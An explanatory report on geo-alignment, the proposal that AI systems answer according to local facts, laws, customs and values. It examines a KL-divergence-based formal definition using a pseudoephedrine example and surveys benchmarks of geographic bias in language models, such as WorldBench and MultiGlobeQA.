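# Geo-alignment of AI systems: local facts, local rules and local values

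## What geo-alignment means and where the idea came from

Geo-alignment is the proposal that an AI system should behave in ways that fit the place concerned. A simple example is the legal age for buying beer, which is 21 in the United States and 18 in France. A chatbot that always answers 21 is wrong for most other countries, even if its sources are good.

Rules like the drinking age vary from place to place, and so do facts, such as how many people live in a city, what grows there, and what a name on the map refers to. Even plain facts can be unsettled. In *GeoAI*, a 2024 essay for the University of Vienna's magazine, the geographer Krzysztof Janowicz pointed out that several hundred definitions of "forest" and "city" are in use, many of them legally binding, and that Wikipedia alone gives dozens of population figures for Vienna.

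Rules are either laws or customs. Legislatures write laws and courts enforce them. Customs are unwritten rules of conduct that people in a place expect one another to follow, such as what colour a bride wears. Values are what people hold to be important, and they can differ even between two towns with the same laws and similar customs. In *Whose Truth?*, the paper that formally defined geo-alignment, Janowicz, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of privacy, which they think many Europeans and many Americans weigh differently against technological convenience.

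It is useful to distinguish facts, rules and values because a system can get one right by getting another wrong. For example, an image generator asked for a picture of company directors may show equal numbers of men and women. This fits a value that many people hold but misrepresents who runs companies today. Whether it is a good answer depends on whether the user wanted the world as it is or as it ought to be, and people in different countries will not all want the same. Law and values can also conflict, as when a government enforces a rule that most residents reject.

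### Alignment, and how a model comes by its behaviour

In AI research, alignment is the problem of getting a system to act in accordance with human intentions and with the norms, values and goals of a society. These sometimes conflict, as when a customer wants a restricted medicine without a prescription and local law forbids the sale. Most research on alignment in its social setting has focused on general technical methods and safety limits, according to the survey *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026). A smaller body of work covers values, morals and cultural norms. Some of it compares a model with the profile of a particular population, which is close to what geo-alignment requires, and some treats values as a fairly stable trait of the model.

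The systems are mostly language models, programs that produce text piece by piece by estimating what is likely to come next. Developers make them in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers until its predictions improve. The model absorbs the facts, phrasings and assumptions of the people who wrote that text. Those people are often not from the places they describe, so a model can be trained on a lot of text about a place but very little written by people who live there. Janowicz observed that most of what is online about the United States comes from the United States, while for many countries in the Global South, in Asia and even in parts of Europe, most of the material comes from the US, France and a few other countries.

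A model fresh from pre-training can continue text well but follows instructions badly, so developers use post-training to teach it how to behave. They give it examples of requests with good responses, then usually have people compare pairs of responses so that further training can push the model towards the preferred ones. This second technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected that it fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. If raters in two countries disagree about whether a reply is polite, averaging their judgments produces a model that suits neither country, or suits whichever supplied more raters.

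There is some evidence that post-training narrows models in this way. Sorensen and colleagues cited their own and others' experiments to suggest that standard procedures might move a model's answers further from the spread of answers in a population. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a thesis, reports that instruction-tuned models were also harder to steer towards subjective judgments and gave only a few answers where many were valid. It also presents Spectrum Tuning, a post-training method that draws on more than 40 datasets and improved both instruction-following and several forms of pluralism. So the narrowing seems to come from how developers post-train models, which they could change.

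They can also leave the model as it is and use retrieval, which means looking up local documents when a question arrives and giving them to the model along with the question. This works well for the drinking age. Janowicz and colleagues doubt that it would capture something like the privacy trade-off, for which there is no statute to retrieve.

### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means aligning AI systems with people's differing values instead of a single average. Sorensen and colleagues set out three forms of it, and most later work, including geo-alignment, starts from their scheme. Under each form, an AI system would respond differently to a question of custom, such as whether dinner guests should take off their shoes at the door.

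An Overton-pluralistic model lays out every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if an overwhelming majority across backgrounds would agree with it. They call it reasonable if the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree. Asked whether guests should take off their shoes, the model would explain that some households insist on it, some would find it odd, and some leave it to the guest. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current chatbots already do some of this, since long answers tend to mention several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*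 (2026) presents a method that trains one small model to give such answers directly. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, joined a general model to several community-specific ones and used another model to summarise the result. The weakness of the Overton approach is that if developers draw the window badly, the model presents fringe views as equal to well-supported ones.

A steerable model takes the perspective that someone requests, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value. The test is whether the response is consistent with that perspective or follows from it. If told that the hosts live in Kyoto, the model would answer for Kyoto. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* includes both adapting models to particular cultures and personalising them to individual users under this heading. Somebody must still decide which perspectives a model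 may adopt. Broad ones can encourage stereotypes, since a request like "Answer as an Indian would" covers well over a billion people.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would. If 70 percent of a town's residents would want the shoes off, the model gives that answer in roughly 70 of 100 separate conversations. This is useful for simulating a survey, but the model will also express a harmful opinion often if that opinion is common. Someone also has to choose the population, and Sorensen and colleagues leave open who that population would be for a general-purpose chatbot.

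None of the three forms suits everything that varies with place. Distribution-matching works poorly for law, because if a tenth of residents have the drinking age wrong, a model that matched their answers would be wrong a tenth of the time. Legal questions need the correct answer for a specified place, which is closer to steering. On values, where residents disagree, a single answer given for the whole place would misrepresent many of them, so one of the other two forms works better.

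### Two ideas from geography

Geographers bring two observations to geo-alignment. The first, spatial heterogeneity, is that places differ, so what holds in one may fail in another. The second, spatial dependence, is that nearby places tend to be alike. For example, temperatures at the equator and in the Arctic differ greatly, but a temperature reading in one village is a good estimate for a village five kilometres away. In *GeoFM*, a review of AI models built for geographic data, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2025) describe these two as the properties that define geography, whatever place is being studied.

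Heterogeneity makes alignment difficult because a rule or habit learned from one country's data can mislead in another, and nobody can survey every district on Earth about everything. Dependence may help, since a system with good information about one region might make a sensible guess about its neighbour. How far this holds for laws and customs, as opposed to temperatures, is an empirical question. A legal border can put different rules on either side of one street. Distant places can also share a rule. Until 2022, Oregon, in the Pacific Northwest, and Mississippi, in the Deep South, both required a prescription for the decongestant pseudoephedrine.

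### How geographers arrived at the term

The idea is somewhat older than the term. Gao (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Geography*, suggested adjusting pre-trained models with local data and input from local participants so that they would respond better to differences between places. In the 2024 essay, Janowicz argued that the truth of a statement can depend on when and where someone makes it, citing the different borders that Google Maps draws around Kashmir for viewers in India and in Pakistan. Janowicz also wondered whether there should be "many local AI". The term appeared in August 2025, when *GeoFM* listed "geo-alignment of AI" among the research challenges for its field and *Whose Truth?* discussed the idea in full.

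*Whose Truth?* is a five-page vision paper, a type of short paper that proposes a direction for research. It appears in the proceedings of ACM SIGSPATIAL, a leading computer science conference on geographic information. It gives a formal definition, which requires a system's answers to stay close to the spread of answers that would suit the place, and suggests future work. It reports no experiments, though it says that in June 2025 several unnamed AI systems gave only a US-centred answer about pseudoephedrine.

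Janowicz and colleagues say that geo-alignment goes beyond pluralistic alignment, and they base much of their argument on the example of pseudoephedrine. Some countries sell the drug over the counter, others require a prescription or forbid it, and sports authorities have at times treated it as doping. US states have different rules on how shops may sell it and how much a customer can buy at once or over a given period, and legislators keep changing these rules. A model that listed every reasonable answer would give a person with a cold pages of legal text. Janowicz and colleagues argue that people want a synthesis from a chatbot, which requires knowing what matters where and when.

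This objection to the Overton approach is convincing, but it is much weaker against steering. A model steered to a customer in Oregon today would give the short answer that geo-alignment is meant to produce, if it had the right information about Oregon. If geo-alignment adds anything to steering, it must be in where that information comes from.

Pluralistic methods need someone to supply the perspectives, usually through surveys or expert annotators, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that expert annotation may be hard to scale. Their scheme lists the perspectives without relating them to one another. Places, however, are related by distance, shared borders and containment, and a rule for a region generally holds for the districts within it. Janowicz and colleagues propose that a model could learn such patterns and use them to fill gaps where data are sparse. They say only that nearby regions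 "may" have similar needs, note that the relevant distance need not be measured in kilometres, and decline to argue that geography determines what people think.

They are less careful when they write that spatial structure is learnable "unlike other dimensions of pluralism", because religions, languages and generations have structure too. A model might predict one Lutheran congregation's views from another's at least as well as it predicts one county's views from a neighboring county's, and we can't tell which kind of similarity predicts better without an experiment. It is still true, more modestly, that place is one useful source of predictions about what people expect, and that alignment researchers had mostly neglected it.

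The paper also describes the core of geo-alignment, particularly social norms, as collective. Populations share norms, and geographers usually use regions to study what populations share. Geo-alignment therefore differs from personalisation, which fits a model to one user. For example, a Viennese person planning a trip to Ohio needs Ohio's rules, even if the chatbot has stored details about their life in Vienna.

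### Uses of the term since 2025

So far the term has been used mainly by the people who coined it and their collaborators. In June 2026 AGILE, a European association of geographic information laboratories, held a workshop in Tartu called *Geography According to Foundation Models*. The workshop listed "Geo-alignment of AI systems" as a topic in the ethics of geographic AI, alongside fairness and representation bias. All three organisers came from the University of Vienna. In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) note that efforts to remove bias from a model rest on social norms that vary by country and region, and that there is only a fine line between sensitivity to context and political influence or even censorship.

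Readers may confuse geo-alignment with a related goal, geographic diversity. *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation* (Liu, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes models that repeatedly return the same place, such as a version of ChatGPT that kept answering "Canada" when asked to name a country. A more diverse model would spread its answers over more countries. That is an improvement when the question isn't about a particular place, but it wouldn't help the person buying beer, who needs a single answer for a specific place.

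In *Geo-Alignment of Vague Cognitive Regions* (June 2026), Karimi, Janowicz and colleagues restate the broad sense of the term, in which AI systems should further many region-dependent goals, values and norms, and then adopt a narrower one. They had several language models mark out regions that have no agreed boundary, such as the Alps, and used "geo-alignment" to mean how closely the models' versions matched one another. Models trained on similar text could agree perfectly about a region and all be wrong according to the people who live there, which would make them geo-aligned in the narrow sense but not the broad one. This report uses the broad sense unless otherwise stated.

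A similar idea has appeared outside geography departments under another name. In *Spatial Alignment*, Hoopes (2026) wants machines that move through physical space, such as autonomous vessels, to follow the norms, laws and preferences of the places where they operate. Hoopes runs Sophia Systems, a laboratory that develops tools for verifying location, and *Spatial Alignment* reflects that focus. A device would need hard-to-forge evidence of where it is, a way to find out which rules apply there, and a means of proving to a sceptic that it will follow them. The geographers' paper is mainly about what a system should answer, and largely takes the location as given. A chatbot may never need to prove where it is, but for a ship near a marine reserve or a DNA synthesiser licensed for a single laboratory, that proof could matter more than the machine's knowledge of local custom.

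## A formal definition and what it leaves open

The definition in *Whose Truth?* compares two sets of probabilities. One describes how often each possible answer would suit the place, and the other how often the system gives that answer. Janowicz and colleagues call a system geo-aligned if the two are close enough for every question and every place. They use these symbols:

- q is a user's question, and Q is the set of all questions.
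- o is an output, meaning one possible answer.
- g is the geographic context, a place together with a time, and G is the set of all such contexts.
- L(o | q, g) is the locally appropriate distribution, the hypothetical spread of answers that would suit question q in context g.
- S(o | q, g) is the spread of answers that the system actually gives.
- D is a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
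- ε (epsilon) is the tolerance, the largest gap that still counts as acceptable.

The definition is then:

For all q in Q and all g in G: D( L(· | q, g), S(· | q, g) ) < ε

The dots mean that D compares the whole distributions, not the probability of any single answer. "For all" is strict because a system fails if the gap is too large for even one question in one place.

### The pseudoephedrine example

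The definition leaves the choice of D open. For their worked example, Janowicz and colleagues use Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure in statistics and machine learning. Roughly, KL is the average penalty for expecting answers to follow one distribution, Q, when they really follow another, P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

For each answer x, you divide its probability under P by its probability under Q, take the natural logarithm, and multiply by the probability under P. Then you add up the results. Where P and Q agree, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The total is never negative and has no upper limit.

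The question in the example is "Can I buy pseudoephedrine over the counter?" and the context is the United States. Janowicz and colleagues suppose that L gives 0.80 to "With an ID.", 0.15 to "Requires prescription." and 0.05 to "Careful with doping." These numbers are invented. They then compare two imaginary systems with L.

The first, S₁, gives the same three answers with probabilities 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001. Its terms are 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.998), or about −0.18; 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.001), or about 0.75; and 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.001), or about 0.20. The total is about 0.77, and both positive terms come from the answers that S₁ almost never gives.

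The second, S₂, has probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Its terms are about 0.107, −0.043 and −0.035, which add up to about 0.03. Janowicz and colleagues conclude that S₂ is better geo-aligned. S₂ mentions doping twice as often as it should, but S₁ gives nearly everyone the same answer even though the rules vary by state.

### How much depends on the measure

Swapping the two distributions gives a KL(S₁‖L) of about 0.21 and a KL(S₂‖L) of about 0.03, so S₂ still scores better, but by a factor of about 6 instead of 27. The weights in the formula come from the first distribution, so the score mostly reflects answers that the system gives too rarely when L is first, and answers that it gives too often when S is first.

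A system that always replied "With an ID." would have an infinite divergence from L, because the formula would divide 0.15 by zero. Users could hardly tell this system from S₁, which gives a different reply in only two conversations out of a thousand.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn about this behaviour of KL and give two bounded alternatives. Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. That average includes every answer found in either distribution, so the result is always finite and, with natural logarithms, never exceeds about 0.69. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's probability. It runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of answers you would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

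The table gives all four scores for S₁, S₂ and two further imaginary systems.

| System | Probabilities | KL(L‖S) | KL(S‖L) | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.070 | 0.198 |
| S₂ | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.100 |
| Always "With an ID." | 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.22 | 0.075 | 0.200 |
| Never mentions doping | 0.85, 0.15, 0 | infinite | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.050 |

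A value for ε is therefore meaningless without a choice of D. The measures even rank the systems differently. By total variation, the system that never mentions doping is closer to L than S₂ is, although it would never warn an athlete. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point with a different example, and recommend reporting both an overall score and a separate check for missing answers.

Researchers who compare models' answers with real survey results already tend to use several measures. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) pairs KL, which picks out neglected minority answers, with the plain sum of differences, and treats both as "comparative tools rather than verdicts". *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, uses three bounded measures. One of them, Wasserstein distance, accounts for the order of the options, so mistaking "agree" for "strongly agree" counts as a smaller error than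 mistaking it for "disagree".

A worse problem is that KL(L‖S) barely penalises answers that have zero probability under L. Suppose a system follows L exactly in 95 percent of conversations, and in the other 5 percent tells people that they can buy as much pseudoephedrine as they like without an ID. Because this unlawful advice has zero probability under L, the formula gives it zero weight. The score rises to about 0.05, only because the other answers have become slightly rarer. That is far better than the 0.77 of S₁, which tells nearly everyone to bring an ID. With the arguments swapped, the score would be infinite. Janowicz and colleagues want to prevent locally inappropriate or illegal outputs, and KL(L‖S) is the wrong direction for that purpose.

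### What the probabilities in L stand for

A better measure would still need a clear L, and the example's L mixes what is lawful with what people want to know. Janowicz and colleagues explain the 0.15 for the prescription answer by differences in state law, and the 0.05 for the doping answer by the number of people who would be interested in it.

Neither number is easy to interpret. Oregon and Mississippi were the last states with a prescription rule, according to the Oregon broadcaster KOIN. Janowicz and colleagues mention in a footnote that both have dropped it. By 2025, "Requires prescription" was no longer the general rule in any state, though it could still be right in special cases. Mississippi's current law, given in the state Board of Pharmacy's *Sale or distribution of products containing limited quantities of pseudoephedrine or ephedrine* (2025), requires a prescription for more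 than 3.6 grams in a day or 7.2 grams in 30 days. Perhaps the 0.15 stands for cases like these, but Janowicz and colleagues don't say so.

The answer about doping depends more on who is asking than on where they are. The South African Institute for Drug-Free Sport lists pseudoephedrine as prohibited in 2026 when its concentration in urine exceeds 150 micrograms per millilitre. That threshold comes from the World Anti-Doping Agency's international list, and it matters to a competitive cyclist in any country but to almost nobody else.

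The question itself is ambiguous because "over the counter" has two meanings. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, explains on one page that federal law bans over-the-counter sales of these medicines, since shops must keep them behind the counter. In an interview published by the FDA (2017), the presenter calls pseudoephedrine "an over-the-counter drug", meaning that customers can buy it without a prescription. Either "no" or "yes, with an ID" can be correct, depending on which meaning the user intends.

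Now suppose the person asking is an adult at a pharmacy in Portland, Oregon. S₂ would tell one in five such people that they need a prescription, which is false for an ordinary purchase. S₁ would tell 998 out of 1,000 to bring an ID, which is correct. The definition ranks S₁ lower, but S₁ is the better system for this buyer.

Janowicz and colleagues could fairly reply that their context was the whole country, and that with g set to Oregon, L would put nearly all its weight on "With an ID." But a system that knows only the country still has no good reason to pick a state's rule at random when it could say that the limits vary and ask which state the user is in. Each user gets only one answer, and as Wu and Bodhwani note, matching a population doesn't guarantee an appropriate response for any particular user.

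A good answer may also combine several points. The best answer for the Portland buyer would be something like "Yes, without a prescription, if you are 18 and have photo ID, up to 3.6 grams at a time and 9 grams in 30 days, but check first if you compete in a sport with drug tests." This contains the first and third answers in the example. For probabilities to add up to 1, the answers must exclude one another, so an evaluator would have to decide where to count this one. If the evaluator counts it as "With an ID.", a system that always gives it has zero probability on the other two answers and an infinite divergence from L. If the evaluator counts it as a fourth answer, the divergence is again infinite and the total variation distance is 1, the worst possible score.

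This is awkward for Janowicz and colleagues, who rejected Overton pluralism because users want a synthesis, not pages of legal text. The statutes partly support them. The pseudoephedrine section of the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Laws 2022* covers tracking software, pharmacists' overrides and a telephone hotline, none of which a person with a cold needs to hear about. But a synthesis is a combined answer, and their example doesn't allow for one. The differences that matter to a buyer may also be small. Oregon's limits are the same as the federal ones, while Mississippi allows 7.2 grams in 30 days instead of 9. A system could explain that in a sentence.

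### Common, approved or right

Someone with a legal question can at least look up the statute, but customs and values have no such text. When applied to them, "appropriate" may mean what people usually do, what they approve of, or what is right.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes conventions from norms. It defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and calls a behaviour normative when a community's usual way of showing approval or disapproval encourages it. People can therefore do something often without a norm favouring it. The paper adds that shared ideas of what is appropriate can also stabilise bad behaviour, so what a community approves of may still be wrong.

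In a hypothetical town, most people who apply for a building permit bribe the clerk, although most residents disapprove and the law forbids it. A newcomer asks a chatbot whether to pay. If L describes what people do, the chatbot should usually recommend the bribe. If L describes what they approve of, it should usually advise against it, and if L describes the law, it should always advise against it. All three are defensible readings of "locally appropriate", but a chatbot built on the first would help keep the practice going against most residents' wishes.

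Wu and Bodhwani make a similar distinction between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. A researcher who wants to simulate the town's permit applicants needs a model that offers the bribe about as often as they do, but the newcomer needs a different system. The formal definition fits both systems equally well, so whoever fills in L decides how the system should act. Who has the authority to fill in L is a separate question.

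Place and time are not enough to determine L either. Leibo and colleagues point out that a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service assistant should behave differently, and this would be true even in the same city on the same day. Janowicz and colleagues allow the tolerance to vary with the system's use, but the right answers also vary with use. Some norms are also hard to put into words. People can tell when a stranger is standing too close, but Leibo and colleagues class this as an implicit norm, which nobody can state precisely as a single rule. To estimate L for such a norm, researchers would have to collect judgments about particular cases.

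### Averages and the meaning of "all places"

The strict definition allows only a pass or a fail, so Janowicz and colleagues suggest measuring the degree of geo-alignment during training, for instance by averaging D over many questions and outputs. They concede that an average will not capture low-probability cases. Those cases can matter most. A system that scores 0.01 on 999 questions and 5 on one question about a dangerous medicine has an average of about 0.015, so it would rank as better aligned than a system that scores a harmless 0.02 on all thousand.

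Averages over people can hide failures in the same way. *DiverValue-Bench* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on profiles of people born in 74 countries and regions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, but alignment differed substantially between countries. The paper warns that a strong overall score can mask large gaps for particular populations.

In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In one group 80 percent say yes, and in the other 20 percent do, but a model reverses these rates. Across both groups together, the yes rate is 50 percent for both the people and the model, so the overall distance is zero, even though the total variation distance within each group is 0.6. If the groups were the northern and southern halves of a country, the model would be perfectly geo-aligned for the country as a whole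 and badly misaligned in both halves.

The words "for all g" would catch this error if G included the two halves as well as the country, but the definition doesn't specify what G includes. A street in Jackson is also in a county, in Mississippi, in the South and in the United States, and each of these could have its own L. Janowicz and colleagues accept that there may be infinitely many regions, and suggest learning the spatial structure or dividing the Earth into a nested grid. Either would give a set of regions that a computer could count, but the choice of unit would still affect the result. An average over states gives Wyoming as much weight as California, and an average over equal areas gives a lot of weight to desert, where few people live.

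A context with only one place in it may also be too simple. Under Mississippi's law, buyers who live in a state that requires a prescription, or who show identification from one, need a prescription in Mississippi too. The answer therefore depends on two places, although this clause may no longer apply to anybody now that Oregon's rule is gone.

### Estimating the two distributions

Janowicz and colleagues give three reasons why L may be hard to estimate. Regions can have vague boundaries or little data, questions can be complex or rare, and the acceptable ε can vary with the question, the place and the use. They regard the second and third as familiar problems in alignment research and concentrate on the first. The third is a problem with ε, which appears in the formula as a single fixed number. If the tolerance must be tighter for medicines than for restaurant tips, ε should be a function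 of q and g. Their follow-up study of vague regions did not estimate L. Karimi and colleagues explain that most such regions have no authoritative boundary to serve as a reference.

Surveys, where they exist, only estimate L. Wu and Bodhwani list sources of error including sample size, weighting, question wording and option order. Translation is another source of error in comparisons between countries. If two systems differ by less than the survey's uncertainty, nobody can tell which is closer to the population.

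S is also uncertain, even though researchers can test the system. With multiple-choice questions, they can read the probability the model assigns to each option, ask the question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state percentages. Wu and Bodhwani caution against treating these methods as interchangeable.

Open questions are harder, as Jo (2026) found in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, using questions from the game show *Family Feud*. On the show, contestants guess how 100 people answered a question such as what people read besides books. Jo generated 100 answers to each question from a small Llama model with about a billion parameters, grouped the ones with similar meanings, such as "umbrella" and "parasol", and calculated a probability for each group. Jo also trained the model to match the human answers. On new questions this lowered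 the average total variation distance by 0.07, to 0.67, but for about a fifth of them the model still produced no answer that any respondent had given. The training also reduced the model's creative ability somewhat. Larger models would probably do better, but for most questions about local custom the target distribution isn't known exactly, as it was here.

### What a usable version would have to specify

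Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for reporting results on pluralistic alignment. Researchers should state which objective they are testing, whose judgments define success, how they sampled those people, how they collected the judgments and the candidate answers, how they obtained the model's answers, and which measure they used. For geo-alignment, evaluators would also have to name the place and the date, say whether the question concerns a fact, a law, a custom or a value, decide how to count combined answers, and set a tolerance that reflects the harm a wrong answer could do.

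For the buyer in Portland, the reference would be the Oregon statute in force that day, and answers could be judged against it without a probability distribution. An adequate answer would say that an adult needs photo ID but no prescription, and would give the two limits. An answer that contradicted the statute would fail, and the tolerance for such failures would be close to zero.

A question about how residents weigh privacy against convenience does require one. For that question, evaluators would need a sample of residents, a bounded measure, a margin of error, and a separate count of the views that the system left out. For the building permit, they would first have to decide whether L should record what applicants do, what residents approve of, or what the law allows, and they would have to publish that decision with the score.

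## What models get wrong about places

L is easy to specify for plain facts, because one answer is right and should get nearly all the probability. Researchers can therefore count a model's mistakes about places without first deciding whose judgment matters.

### Less accurate about poorer countries

A simple way to look for gaps in a model's knowledge is to ask it the same question about every country. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) did this with 20 language models released in 2023, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2. It used 11 statistics that the World Bank publishes for almost every country, such as population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person, which gave 2,225 questions per model. The prompt told the model to reply with only a number, and a program compared that number with the World Bank's average for the past three years.

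The score is the difference between the answer and the true figure, divided by the larger of the two. It ranges from 0 for a perfect answer to nearly 1 for a very inaccurate one. For a country of 10 million people, answers of 5 million and 20 million both score 0.5.

The average error was about 1.5 times as high for Sub-Saharan Africa (0.461) as for North America (0.316). All 15 countries with the smallest errors were high-income, and all 15 with the largest were low-income. Every model's error differed by at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions.

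The scoring may account for part of this. Many poor countries emit only a small fraction of a tonne of carbon dioxide per person, so an answer of 0.2 tonnes when the true figure is 0.1 scores 0.5, while an error of the same size for the United States would barely change the score. A model could also do well on electricity access in rich countries by always answering 100 percent. But scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was also large for renewable energy's share of consumption, which tends to be high in poor countries.

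Some of the models' answers cited the World Bank. Moayeri and colleagues checked 650 of these and found an average error of 0.465, so the citation did not indicate that an answer was accurate.

The bias extends to matters of opinion. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* that models gave lower ratings for morality, intelligence and attractiveness to places with poorer living conditions, including most of Africa. The rank correlation between ratings and living conditions was as high as 0.70, where 1 would mean that both put places in the same order. The size of the bias varied a lot between models. No statistic could show such ratings to be right or wrong, so this is prejudice rather than faulty recall, but it affects many of the same places.

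Later tests suggest the gap in recall has persisted. *TiEBe* (2025), a set of more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, revealed large regional differences in every model tested. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports that every model studied was better at checking statements from the Global North than those from the Global South.

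The most recent evidence is *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), which tested 34 models on questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. The score penalises both missing and invented items. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 did best with 36.5 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 35.0. Models generally did best on North and South America and worst on Africa and Asia. South America's high placing suggests that wealth isn't the only factor. However, 78 percent of the questions are centred on the US, and only about 2,000 cover the rest of the world.

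*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gives a counterexample, in which a model called Velvet-14B answered 66 percent of 341 questions about Africa correctly, but only 59 percent of 4,288 questions about Europe. However, Velvet-14B is only one fairly small model, and it was asked different questions about each continent. People who write trivia may choose easier questions about places they expect their audience to know less about. *WorldBench* asks for the same statistics everywhere, so it is better evidence of a gap, even though the models it tested are old.

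A general factual benchmark can easily fail to show the gap. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) audited SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, and found that only 362 of its questions, or 8.4 percent, refer to the Global South. A model that got every one of these wrong could still score above 91 percent. The 362 questions include 128 about Colombia, which come from colonial administrative records.

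Researchers have paid less attention to differences within countries. Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker note that most geographic tests cover whole countries or regions, and they built *LocalBench* to test county-level knowledge. Questions about a school board or a bus route depend on this local knowledge more than on national figures such as the unemployment rate.

### Why recall is uneven, and how far retrieval helps

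Training data is the most obvious possible explanation for why models' errors vary by country. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) links factual recall to the size of the model and the frequency of the topic, and people write far more about some countries than others. However, Moayeri and colleagues point out that the World Bank publishes its figures for all countries and that its data are probably in many models' training sets, so the facts may be available even for countries that people rarely write about. They also found that the error did not correlate well with a country's population or total GDP, and that its strongest correlation, about −0.40, was with GDP per worker. They suspect that training data plays a large part, but did not test this.

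Giving models the facts reduces their errors, as we would expect if the problem is recall. *WorldBench* tested one of its 20 models, from Cohere, with and without web retrieval. Retrieval cut the model's average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02, which is about the gap between randomly chosen groups of countries. In *ListQA*, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6 to 84.7 when Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran supplied the Wikipedia page that contained the answer.

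That second result is a best case, because someone had already found the right page. A deployed system has to find the page itself, and for a small town in Chad, one may not exist.

### Working out where things are

A model can correctly locate two towns and still get the distance between them wrong. The spatial relations that researchers test include distance, direction, containment (whether a village is inside a district) and topology (whether two areas touch, overlap or cross).

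*MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) contains 46,060 such questions covering 201 countries and territories. One example is "What is the minimum distance from Koibi to the boundary of Metekel?" Metekel is a zone in western Ethiopia. To answer unaided, a model would have to recall the location of Koibi and the outline of Metekel, find the nearest point on that outline, and calculate the distance along the Earth's curved surface.

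A program wrote the question by filling the two blanks in a template with names from a geographic database. It drew separately from 12 groups of places, sorted by national income and population density, so that cities in rich countries would not dominate. It then calculated the answer by querying the stored coordinates and outlines, and discarded impossible results, such as a distance greater than the Earth's circumference. A model's answer to a distance question counts as correct if it falls within a set tolerance of the calculated one, while a yes-or-no answer must match exactly.

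Böckling and colleagues tested nine models on a sample of 4,979 questions under several conditions. Eight were small or medium-sized open-weight models, and the ninth was Gemini-3-Flash.

| What the model had | Percent correct, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| The question only | 12.4 to 22.7 |
| The question, with reasoning before the answer | 4.5 to 24.6 |
| Code and web search | 14.2 to 31.8 |
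| Code and a geographic database | 29.5 to 49.0 |
| The correct facts, without code | 29.6 to 57.0 |
| The correct facts and code | 13.5 to 65.3 |

Every model on its own scored below 28.8, the score from always giving the most common answer for each type of question, partly because refusals count as wrong answers. Given only the question, Qwen3.5-35B scored 17.3, but it was right on 57.4 percent of the questions it answered. When a model can't work out a distance, a refusal is better for a traveller than a made-up figure.

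Unaided models averaged 54.7 percent on topology questions, but this is weak evidence of a strength. Most of those questions have yes-or-no answers, and on yes-or-no questions in general, only one of the nine models did better than a strategy of always saying no.

Stronger models do better. On a separate set of 109 questions, Claude-Fable-5.1 got 73.4 percent right, and the best of the other models got 64.2 percent. Claude-Fable-5.1 still got more than a quarter wrong, even though it had its own tools and all the correct facts it needed.

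### What code fixes and what it hides

Few current systems need to do this geometry unaided. According to Janowicz and colleagues, models from 2023 and 2024 judged the relations between shapes directly from lists of coordinates, but by 2025 systems were loading the shapes into a Python script and using Shapely, a standard geometry library, for the calculation. For the Ethiopian example, the script would read in a point and an outline and return the shortest distance between them. A system can also get the point and the outline from a map service instead of recalling them.

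Using code removes arithmetic errors and misjudged overlaps. For seven of the eight open-weight models in *MultiGlobeQA*, adding code when the models already had the correct facts raised the score by 7 to 26 points. The eighth, GLM-4.7-Flash, often ran out of steps and did worse. With both facts and code, the average score was 85 percent for direction and 86 percent for coordinates.

Models still almost never gave the correct population within a certain radius of a place, even with the relevant facts. On questions about grid cells, which are codes for small patches of the Earth's surface, they averaged 11 percent. In 61 percent of these cases they called a function that does not exist, usually because it belonged to an outdated version of the library. When the models had to look places up in the database, at least one lookup found nothing on 17 to 44 percent of questions, depending on the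 model.

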